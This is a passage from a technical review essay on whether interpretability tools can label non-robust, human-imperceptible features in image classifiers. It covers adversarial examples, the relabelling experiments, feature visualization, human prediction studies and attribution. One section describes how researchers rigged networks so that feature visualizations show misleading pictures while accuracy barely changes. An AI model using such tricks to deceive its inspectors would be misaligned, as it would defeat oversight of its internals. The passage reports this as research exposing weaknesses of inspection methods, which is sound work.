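# Can interpretability tools name concepts built on features humans cannot perceive?

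## What non-robust features are and what a label for one must do

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for these steps by adjusting millions of weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. An engineer can therefore read every number inside a classifier without knowing what any of them represents.

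Interpretability research tries to fill that gap, often by labeling directions. A layer's activations for a picture, say 2,048 of them, are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through this space, and a single number gives the point's position along it. If that number is high for tigers and tabby cats and low for most other pictures, a researcher may label the direction "striped fur". This assumes that the direction responds to something people can notice and have a word for. But classifiers also rely on non-robust features, which are signals that predict the correct class well but mean nothing to people. Whether anyone can label the directions that respond to these signals depends on what exactly a non-robust feature is and how much a label must do.

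### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Researchers discovered non-robust features by studying a fault in classifiers, their vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's output. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image of an elephant that a classifier labels correctly at first, but confidently labels a clock after such a change.

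Finding a perturbation uses the same calculus as training. Training a network means calculating how the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) would change with each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change with each pixel. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the answer worse, or that makes a chosen wrong answer more likely, and repeats. Whenever the picture differs from the original by more than a fixed limit ε, the attacker brings it back to the limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

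Setting the limit requires a measure of distance. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, limit the change in each pixel value to 4/255, or four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each number by less than 0.01.

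Adversarial training is the usual defence. It computes the worst perturbation within the limit for each training picture, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. The resulting model is robust but somewhat less accurate on clean pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary model labelled 95.25% of clean test pictures correctly and none under attack, while a robust model labelled 90.83% correctly when clean and 70.90% under attack.

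### A signal spread over ten thousand pixels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explained that loss of accuracy with an artificial task, and a slightly altered version of it makes a good running example. Take pictures of 10,000 grey pixels that belong to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Every pixel is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of one, plus a tiny shift of 0.03·y·s_i. Here s_i is either +1 or −1. A coin toss fixed it for each pixel once and for all, so the same pattern of signs sits in every picture, upright in one class and inverted in the other. (Tsipras and colleagues shift all the pixels the same way; the random signs only make sure that the pattern resembles nothing.)

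Someone who knows a pixel's sign s_i and guesses the class from that pixel alone will be right only 51.2% of the time. If they instead multiply each of the 10,000 pixels by its sign and sum the products, the shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of only 100. The sum is therefore on average three standard deviations to the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues give the general condition for more than 99% accuracy as a shift of at least 3/√d for d pixels, which is 0.03 for 10,000 pixels.

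An adversary can move every pixel by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of the pixel's ordinary fluctuation. The average shift then goes from +0.03 to −0.03 and the sum from +300 to −300, so a classifier that relies on the sum is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The size of the change matters much less than its direction. If the adversary chose the sign of each move by coin toss, the sum would typically change by about 6 instead of 600.

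The original task also includes a single strong coordinate, which takes the values +1 and −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. A nudge of 0.06 is far too small to flip it, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better, a classifier must use the faint signal, which makes it vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task gets at most 19% under attack. More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from how the task generates its pictures.

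### Usefulness and robustness as averages

Ilyas and colleagues turned this idea into definitions. They define a feature as any function f that takes an input and returns a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the whole data set. How furry an image looks is a feature if we can put a number on it, and so is the signed sum in the running example. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are as follows.

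- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. The symbol E stands for the average over the data, so the formula requires f to be high, on average, for one class and low for the other.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ. The minimum stands inside the average: for each picture separately, the adversary picks the allowed change δ that hurts most.
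- A useful non-robust feature is one that is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. A small allowed change to each picture can turn its correlation with the label negative.

After rescaling, the signed sum has a usefulness of about 0.95. If the adversary may move each pixel by 0.06, the worst-case average is about −0.95, an exact reversal. If the limit is 0.02, the sum still averages +100 after the attack, and the same feature counts as robust. Robustness in this sense therefore depends on both the feature and the set of allowed changes.

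In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total as its answer. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the last hidden layer as the features. This connects their definitions to directions, because a picture's position along any direction is the value of one feature. Ordinary training increases the weight of any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

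Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the definition of a useful non-robust feature admits some odd cases. Adding a robust, useful feature such as furriness to a brittle, useless one produces a mixture that meets the definition, even though only the furriness is predictive. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this in their paper. They answered that such mixtures could not produce the results of their main experiment, which therefore supports a stronger claim than the definitions can express. The mixtures still matter for labeling directions, because one of the two components is a feature that humans can name.

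### The relabelling experiment

To show that real photographs contain features that fit these definitions, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all appear to be mislabeled.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50 (a widely used network of fifty layers), on the normal training set.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class t. In one version t was random. In the other the original class fixed it, so that for instance every picture of one animal got the next animal on the list as its target.
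3. With 100 steps of projected gradient descent they found a nearly identical picture that the classifier assigned to t.
4. They stored that picture with the label t. To a person it looks like a dog that somebody has carelessly filed under "cat".
5. They trained a fresh network on the stored pictures alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled test pictures.

The fresh network learned something useful from the perturbations, which should not have happened if they were only glitches of the first classifier. With random targets, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups. With fixed targets, it reached 43.7% and 64.4%. Networks trained on the untouched data reach 95.3% and 96.6%.

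The lower numbers are stronger evidence, because with fixed targets the visible content of the pictures reliably predicts the wrong answer, and a network that learned from it would systematically mislabel the test set. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-10 by shifting the test labels in the same way. The network's predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true ones 43.7%. When they repeated the construction with a robust model as the source of the perturbations, the pattern reversed, with 65.5% of predictions matching the shifted labels and 5.8% the true ones. A robust model's perturbations add few non-robust features, so the new network relied on the visible content instead.

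The 64.4% score on Restricted ImageNet is less far above a trivial score than it looks. By the class ranges that Ilyas and colleagues list, dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the set, so a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each category supplied equally many test pictures. The network is unlikely to have reached its score this way, because the targets in the relabelled training sets were either evenly spread or shifted by one class, which gave it no reason to favour "dog". The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the ten classes are of equal size.

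Goh (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Robust Feature Leakage*, which was that the perturbations might also have carried faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels wipe out its correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes every picture a little towards its new label. A cat labelled "cat" ends up at 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" at 0.9, and a network can learn from this small but consistent correlation. Goh measured the effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier, simple enough that he could prove their robustness. A linear model given only these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR test set after training on the random-target pictures, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target ones. He compared the 23.5 points with a total of 88 and called them a weak lower bound, since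 more complicated robust features could leak more. (The 88 is close to the Restricted ImageNet result. The share would be larger against the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, although guessing would give 10 of the 23.5 points.) He found no leakage on the fixed-target pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and illustrated it with the cat-and-dog feature. They added that this worry was one of the main reasons they built the fixed-target set. In that set, the robust features indicate the original class, and a small change cannot make them indicate the new one. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was stronger evidence. The case for useful non-robust features therefore rests mostly on that set's 43.7%, because the higher 63.3% mixes the effects of robust and non-robust features.

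Mouton and colleagues later repeated the experiment on five collections of small medical images and found accuracies well above chance on all of them, for example 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it gives 50%. They used only random targets, so an unknown part of these scores may come from leaked robust features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. The fixed-target figure is about ten points lower than the original but still more than three times chance.

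Crawford and colleagues also showed that not every adversarial perturbation works through a feature of the data. Using a method Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019, they computed perturbations that fool one network but don't affect the outputs of others with the same design and training but a different random start. Networks trained on the perturbed pictures reached only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, so there was nothing in the pictures to learn. Crawford and colleagues call these perturbations adversarial bugs. Small random crops, rotations and colour shifts made about 86% of them harmless, while ordinary perturbations kept their effect about 95% of the time. For interpretability, this means that a perturbation that changes a direction's value isn't enough to show that the direction tracks a signal in the data. The change may be an accident of one set of weights,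 in which case there is nothing in the world to name. Engstrom and colleagues had said in 2019 that they never meant to exclude such bugs.

Other researchers doubt that these signals should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust data from ordinary classifiers and used it to train networks by methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture or removing noise from it. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieves on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the non-robust data scored 0.645 for training with labels but 0.074 for contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. The robust data scored 0.880 and 0.775. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to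 one way of training. That may well be right, and it narrows the claim that these signals belong to the data. But the classifiers people want to inspect are very often trained with labels, so the labelling problem remains. A rival account, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), emphasizes superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

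### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features in their abstract as "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and they conclude from this that explanations of a model that uses them cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. The step from brittle to incomprehensible is an inference, because their formulas contain a data set, a function and a set of allowed changes, but no term for what humans can understand.

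Later papers often make the inference that non-robust features are imperceptible part of the definition. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces them as subtle, high-frequency patterns that humans cannot perceive, and Li and colleagues contrast "human-imperceptible" non-robust features with perceptible robust ones. Mouton and colleagues more carefully define the features by their behaviour under attack and call the lack of human meaning a side effect that holds "generally". The word "imperceptible" has three different meanings in this literature.

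The phrase "features humans cannot perceive" can refer to a small change to a picture that nobody can see. It can also refer to a faint pattern that is already in the unaltered picture but is below the threshold of human vision. Or it can refer to an unrecognised pattern, which people can see clearly but cannot interpret.

The definition of a non-robust feature limits the size of a change by a distance, ε, not by whether people can perceive it. Researchers choose ε hoping that people will not notice changes of that size, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle adversarial changes can also influence human perception. A small change can also erase a signal that people can see. For example, a careful viewer might just make out a texture of regular stripes in very low contrast. A change of the same low contrast would erase the stripes, so a feature that measures them may well be non-robust,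 even though it has an obvious name.

The running example meets all three descriptions, each for a different reason. A change of 0.06 per pixel is small beside noise of size one. The pattern, at 0.03, is buried in that noise. If the 10,000 signs were printed in full black and white, everyone could see them, but they would look like television static. Raising the contrast makes a faint pattern visible but not recognizable, so for labelling it matters a great deal whether the problem is faintness or recognition.

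Studies disagree about how badly people do with patterns they do not recognise. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people reliably anticipated the labels that machines give to a wide range of adversarial pictures, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to the design of the tests, in which people chose from a short list of answers and could guess from superficial cues such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. The two results are compatible if people get just enough information from such pictures to prefer one offered answer to another. The more pessimistic result is the relevant one for someone who has to write a label without a list of options.

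### Three kinds of label and three tests

A label for a direction can take several forms. A word label uses ordinary language, such as "striped fur" or "dog's ear". A mathematical description specifies the signal exactly, by a formula, a template or a band of frequencies, whether or not there is a word for it. In the running example, it is the list of 10,000 signs and the rule "multiply and add". A source label names what produced the signal, such as a camera model or JPEG compression. If the sign pattern came from the uneven sensitivity of one camera's sensor, that camera's name would be a source label.

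A label in any of these forms can be useless. The word label "texture" is one example. Whatever its form, a usable label must pass tests of prediction, separation and intervention, and "striped fur" is a convenient example for trying them.

To test prediction, someone who knows the label but not the direction's values sorts new pictures into those that should score high and those that should not. If the label is right, zebras, tigers and tabby cats score high, and lions, parrots and fire engines do not. The pictures have to be new because a person who describes the twenty highest-scoring pictures can always find some phrase that fits those twenty.

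Separation is harder, because many things occur together in photographs. Striped fur appears with stripes in general, fur in general, tigers, and tall grass in the background. A direction that responds to any of these would score high on most pictures of tigers, so the label "striped fur" would predict its scores quite well while being wrong. Telling them apart requires pictures in which they appear separately, such as a striped deckchair, a lion, a zebra in a car park, and grass without an animal in it. Non-robust features raise the same problem, since the brittle signal for "cat" occurs together with visible cats in natural pictures. A direction driven by that signal will score high on pictures of cats and look like a direction for visible cats. The fixed-target pictures of Ilyas and colleagues deliberately separate the two by adding the brittle signal for one class to pictures that visibly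 show another.

Intervention requires that a person can use the label to add the signal to a picture or remove it, and that the direction's value then changes as expected. If the label is "striped fur", the value should rise when an artist paints stripes on a horse and fall when the artist paints over a zebra's stripes. In the running example, adding the correct sign pattern shifts the signed sum by 600, but a person who labels the pattern "static" and adds their own static at the same strength shifts it by only about 6.

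Even an exact copy of a signal may not have the same effect in another picture. Zhang and colleagues looked for ImageNet photographs that an ordinary model gets wrong and a robust one gets right, on the theory that brittle signals caused the errors. In their main comparison, these made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the 50,000 validation pictures, depending on the pair of models. (Some must be there only because any two models differ on borderline pictures.) When they filtered out the fine detail, the ordinary model got 31.8% of those photographs right. When they instead transplanted the fine detail, unaltered, onto other photographs, the model gave the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. Separating a photograph's fine detail and coarse structure and then recombining them preserved the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. They infer that the fine detail causes the error only in combination with the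 coarse structure of its own picture. If so, a label for such a signal would have to describe the combination.

The test was severe, though, because both models already classified every receiving photograph correctly. The transplanted detail had to overcome strong evidence for the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the model switched to the same wrong class. A signal could have changed the value of the relevant direction considerably in every photograph without changing any answer, so an intervention test for a label should measure that value directly.

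## How feature visualization draws what activates a direction

A researcher who wants to label a direction needs something to look at. The simplest material is the set of photographs that score highest on it. A computer can also draw a picture that scores higher than any photograph, a technique that researchers call feature visualization. Most later studies build on the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*. They drew a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. (A channel is one pattern detector applied at every position in the picture, and researchers often treat it as a single unit.)

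Olah and colleagues argued for drawing mainly because photographs mix what activates a unit with things that merely accompany it. If a unit responds to fur, its top photographs will also contain eyes, ears and lawns, whereas optimisation favours adding something only if it raises the activation. One GoogLeNet unit shows how drawings can lead to a label. Its first drawing contained two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then drew several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they settled on fur texture. When they checked this against photographs, the strongly activating ones included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, which would not be expected if the unit detected dogs' heads.

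People can see fur, however. For a non-robust feature, the result depends on how the optimiser produces the picture and what the optimiser's designers allow in it.

### Climbing the gradient

1. The researcher chooses a number to maximise. It can be the activation of one neuron, the average over a channel, or the score for a class. For a direction v, it is the dot product v·a(x), where a(x) is the layer's list of activations for the picture x.
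2. The computer starts from a picture of random noise.
3. It calculates how the chosen number would change with each pixel, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it.
4. It repeats this many times. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps.

Feature visualization is almost the same procedure as an adversarial attack, except that the image can change by any amount and the target can be an activation inside the network instead of the final output.

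In the running example, where a faint pattern of random signs separates two classes of 10,000-pixel pictures, the direction's value is the signed sum of the pixel values. Brightening pixel i by a small amount changes the sum by its sign, s_i, times that amount, whatever the rest of the picture looks like. Every optimisation step therefore brightens the pixels with sign +1 and darkens those with sign −1, and the pattern soon drowns out the starting noise. The sign pattern has the highest sum of all pictures with the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), so the optimiser has found the right answer, although it looks like static. With every pixel at +1 or −1, the pattern's length is 100 and its sum is 10,000, while ordinary pictures of the positive class have an average sum of 300.

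Olah and colleagues found similar results in real networks, where free optimisation produces pictures dominated by noise and high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates over very few pixels. They could not fully explain this but suspected that it was caused by layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive a larger share than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. They also thought the noise was closely related to adversarial examples, and that it activates neurons in a way that does not occur in real life. They concluded that one has to constrain the optimisation to learn how a network handles real pictures.

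### Constraints that make the picture readable

A constraint can be a penalty, in which case the computer looks for the picture x that maximises a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the picture is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A frequency penalty either uses the differences between neighbouring pixels as R or blurs the picture slightly after every step. This suppresses static, but it also suppresses edges, because both consist of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

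Fourier parameterisation describes a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that cross the whole frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The computer adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that lets the coarse waves grow faster. It can still produce any picture, and the best possible picture stays the same, but a search of practical length ends at a different one. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their scaling only sped up the search or also kept it away from certain solutions.

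They combined it with small random transformations. Before each step, the computer shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This leaves only patterns that keep the activation high under all these changes. It rules out the sign pattern of the running example, because a shift of one pixel lines up nearly every sign with a neighbouring pixel's sign in the sum instead of its own. If the 10,000 pixels form a square that wraps around at the edges, and the computer maximises the average activation over all shifts of up to 16 pixels, the best picture's average is only about 3% of the original maximum. The loss should be smaller in a real convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position and so tolerates shifts much better than the signed sum.

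The strongest constraint is a learned image prior, which limits the search to pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. The results look most like photographs, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked for a constraint that works on newer networks without a generator. They found that when the older Fourier method was applied to a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, it produced images with far more high-frequency energy than natural images. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases. They chose phase because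 experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by it. The constraint is therefore based on photographs and human vision rather than on the classifier.

### What the constraints remove

Ilyas and colleagues objected to this approach because, if classifiers rely on signals that look like noise, a method that suppresses noise hides features that are meaningful and predictive for the model. They named *Feature Visualization* as one example.

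In the running example, a simple constraint can remove most of the signal. Suppose the computer may use only the coarsest 1% of the frequencies, or 100 of the 10,000 wave components. Random signs spread their energy (squared strength) about evenly over all frequencies, so these 100 components hold about 1% of it and the other 99% is lost. The full sign pattern has length 100, and the part within the permitted frequencies has length of about √100 = 10. A picture of length 100 can therefore reach a sum of at most about 100 × 10 = 1,000, or 10% of the maximum without the constraint. A viewer would see soft light and dark patches and would naturally label them something like "clouds", but that label would fit almost any other random pattern limited to the same frequencies.

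MACO would do better here because it keeps all the frequencies. In photographs, the magnitude of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. With those magnitudes and freely chosen phases, the best picture would reach nearly 60% of the free maximum, before any random cropping. But the coarse waves would still supply most of the visible contrast, so a person would again see clouds and could not pick out the signal, even though the picture contains much of it.

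The example is deliberately extreme. A real brittle signal may lie partly in coarse frequencies, in which case a readable picture would show more of it. The objection also holds only if the static in real visualizations is a signal, but it could be the checkerboard artefact that Olah and colleagues described.

Ilyas and colleagues paired each training photograph with an unrelated starting photograph. They then altered the starting photograph, without imposing a prior, until its activations in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier matched those of the training photograph. The altered pictures tended to look more like the starting photographs than the ones they were meant to match. They were still given the labels of the matched photographs and used to train a new network. That network classified ordinary test photographs well, even when its design differed from the first classifier's,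 but it had almost no robustness. The changes an unconstrained optimiser makes to a picture must therefore include signals that also occur in real photographs.

That is good evidence for the objection, but it doesn't show that all the static is signal. Ilyas and colleagues matched a whole layer, which is a different task from maximising one direction. Some perturbations, such as those Nakkiran constructed, fool one network, but other networks learn nothing useful from them. Unconstrained visualizations probably contain both useful and useless static. Nobody can separate the two by eye, and the usual constraints suppress both.

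Fel and colleagues measured how much activation is lost when pictures are made more readable, using FlexiViT, a vision transformer. With all of MACO's components, their pictures raised the score of the target class to 5.12. Without the random cropping and added noise, the score reached 11.7, but the pictures were less natural by both of their measures. For the older Fourier method, removing the random transformations raised the score from 3.22 to 12.4. The more readable pictures therefore reached less than half the score of the less readable ones with MACO, and about a quarter with the Fourier method, though some of the difference may be due to artefacts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a model's spurious features.

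### How well people predict activations from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the drawings help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw reference pictures that activated a GoogLeNet channel strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With drawings made by the method of Olah and colleagues, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With photographs as references, they were right 92% of the time and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 people, and when people saw only one reference picture, they were right 65%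 of the time with drawings and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

The task was as easy as Borowski and colleagues could make it, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated it on a larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), with 767 units from nine models and more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs again helped more than drawings for every model where they compared the two. For two of the models, they also made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and from correspondingly milder cases at the low end. Accuracy fell almost to chance with drawings and also fell sharply with photographs.

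Feature visualization therefore passes the prediction test for extreme cases on some models but does poorly on less extreme ones. Even the good scores are weak evidence about non-robust features. The top photographs for a direction driven by the brittle signal for "cat" will mostly show cats, and a participant who sees nine of them will correctly choose a cat over a lorry without noticing the signal. The task tests prediction on ordinary photographs, where visible features that correlate with the signal are as useful for prediction as the signal itself. This may be part of why photographs beat drawings in the task. Borowski and colleagues raised the possibility that the features a network is actually sensitive to are imperceptible.

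Fel and colleagues borrowed a design that comes closer to the separation test. Each of their 174 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and judged which copy would activate the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so recognising it is not enough to answer correctly. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than people who saw drawings by the older method, which gave no significant improvement over no drawings. But these were output units, each of which stands for a class that already has a name. Covering a square also works best for signals concentrated in one place, and a brittle signal may be spread over the whole picture.

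### Drawings and photographs take different routes

A more basic doubt is whether a unit responds to its own visualization as it does to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first built networks in which it does not. They started with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, then added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations in progress. This is easy because visualizations start from noise, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. A new unit copies the feather unit on photographs and the donut unit on everything else, so it detects feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a donut. By installing such circuits throughout the last layer of GoogLeNet, they could give every unit a misleading visualization, even the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1%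 to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to do this without a classifier. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, as in the running example, where the sums are 10,000 and 300. An added unit that outputs zero until the activation exceeds the highest value any photograph reaches will therefore affect only the visualizations. With such units, the researchers made all 512 units of one layer in a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

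Most networks have probably not been tampered with in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues next examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a class's visualization with those caused by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most of the network, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a visualization can have odd colours and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss because those layers supposedly detect object parts. The absence of brittle signals from the visualizations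 might explain some of it, but we cannot tell how much from this comparison.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can conclude from such pictures. A user who knows the inputs that minimise and maximise a function, and its values there, can guess the midpoint of those values for any other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, because another function of the same kind can have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between. In most cases the user cannot even be sure whether a new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

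This is a worst-case result, so people may still guess well about typical units. How much it rules out depends on what the user already knows. The paper's list of functions that nobody can predict from the extremes includes a weighted sum of many pixels. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the maximizing image has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. In the running example, all the weights have the same size. Someone who knew that could read the whole direction off the unconstrained picture and predict every value exactly, as long as the static was left in.

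### Clearer pictures from robust models

Researchers can also change the network instead of constraining the drawing. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised individual coordinates of the last hidden layer, without any prior, in ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks. The ordinary network's pictures often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The robust network's pictures showed recognisable content, which stayed the same for different starting images and also appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most.

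This happens because adversarial training makes a network give little weight to signals that small changes can reverse. The optimiser then gains little from adding faint static and has to make large changes to the picture. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by altering one photograph to make its activations match those of another. A small change was enough to come close in the ordinary network, but the robust network required changes much larger than those used in its training. Ilyas and colleagues add a mathematical argument for a simplified case with two bell-shaped clouds of data. In that case, robust training can bring the gradient closer, in the worst case, to the line that joins the two class averages.

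Zimmermann and colleagues included a robust ResNet-50 in their study. People using drawings predicted its units' responses substantially better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50's units. Only GoogLeNet had comparable results. Photographs were still far more helpful than drawings, even for the robust model.

Pictures from a robustly trained model do not label the directions of the ordinary model, because robust training produces a different network with different weights. The hundredth coordinate of one has no special connection to the hundredth coordinate of the other. More importantly, the pictures are clear because the robust network no longer relies on the signals in question. In the original task by Tsipras and colleagues, for instance, a robust model would use the one strong coordinate rather than the signed sum. Its visualization would be a single bright pixel, which accurately depicts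 the robust model but does not show the sign pattern.

### Recognisable pictures of "non-robust" channels

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, claim to have drawn non-robust features directly and found them recognisable. For each picture, they add random noise to every channel of a network's last convolutional layer. They tune the amount for each channel, balancing the correct answer against a term that keeps the noise close to the channel's natural variation. They count channels that tolerate more noise than a threshold as robust and the rest as non-robust, then draw a picture for each group. When an attack makes the network classify a picture as a bell pepper, for example, the non-robust channels also give the answer "bell pepper", and their drawings resemble the class that the attack produced. On attacked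 CIFAR-10 pictures, the answer from the non-robust channels alone matched the network's wrong answer more than 92% of the time.

Kim and colleagues say their recognisable pictures of non-robust features contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who called such features incomprehensible. But Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on adversarially trained networks and drew the pictures with the usual frequency penalties and transformations. Both choices are known to produce recognisable pictures, so this result is unsurprising. They also define "non-robust" by sensitivity to noise inside the network, instead of the sensitivity to small input changes that Ilyas and colleagues meant.

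The sorting raises another problem. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, one of their networks is right 79.73% of the time with all its channels, but 99.87% of the time with only the "robust" ones. This is probably because the procedure uses each picture's correct label to decide which channels are robust, so the selection reveals the label. If the procedure favours channels that support the correct class, the channels left over after a successful attack will naturally support the wrong one, and the agreement of more than 92% is less informative than it looks.

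Even if the sorting were sound, the drawing would only let a reader identify the class that the channels support. The attack made the network classify the picture as "bell pepper" without adding anything that looks like a pepper. Someone who relied on the label "bell pepper" would wrongly expect low values for that picture. The label correctly describes what the channels contribute to the classification, but it omits the pixel pattern that activated them.

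The intervention test measures the same gap. Engstrom and colleagues could add a chosen visible feature to a photograph by raising one coordinate of a robust network, so drawing and intervention agree for such networks. They don't agree in the running example, where the cloudy picture made from 1% of the frequencies, added at an average strength of 0.06 per pixel, raises the signed sum by only about 60, against 600 for the true sign pattern. The unconstrained drawing raises it by the full 600 and so passes the test, but only if it is copied pixel by pixel, because a person asked to describe it in words would call it static.

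## How attribution locates the signal in an image

Attribution starts with a real photograph, whereas feature visualization generates a synthetic image. Attribution divides the network's output among the photograph's pixels, usually as a heat map. The output can be the score for a class or, when the goal is to label a direction, the photograph's position along that direction.

### From gradients to shares of credit

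Most attribution methods start from the input gradient, the list of derivatives ∂F/∂x_i, where F is the output and x_i is the value of pixel i. Each derivative is the rate at which F would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attackers use the same derivatives to compute adversarial perturbations. Software usually displays the absolute value |∂F/∂x_i|, so a bright spot marks a pixel to which F is sensitive, whether brightening it would raise or lower F.

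A pixel can have a large derivative and still contribute nothing to the output F, for instance if its value is zero. Gradient times input therefore multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, giving pixel i the credit x_i·∂F/∂x_i. If F is a weighted sum of the pixels, these credits add up to F. In a deep network, they can be badly wrong. Suppose a score rises with the contrast of an animal's stripes until the contrast reaches half its maximum, then stays at 1. At full contrast the gradient is zero, so the stripes get no credit although they produced the whole score.

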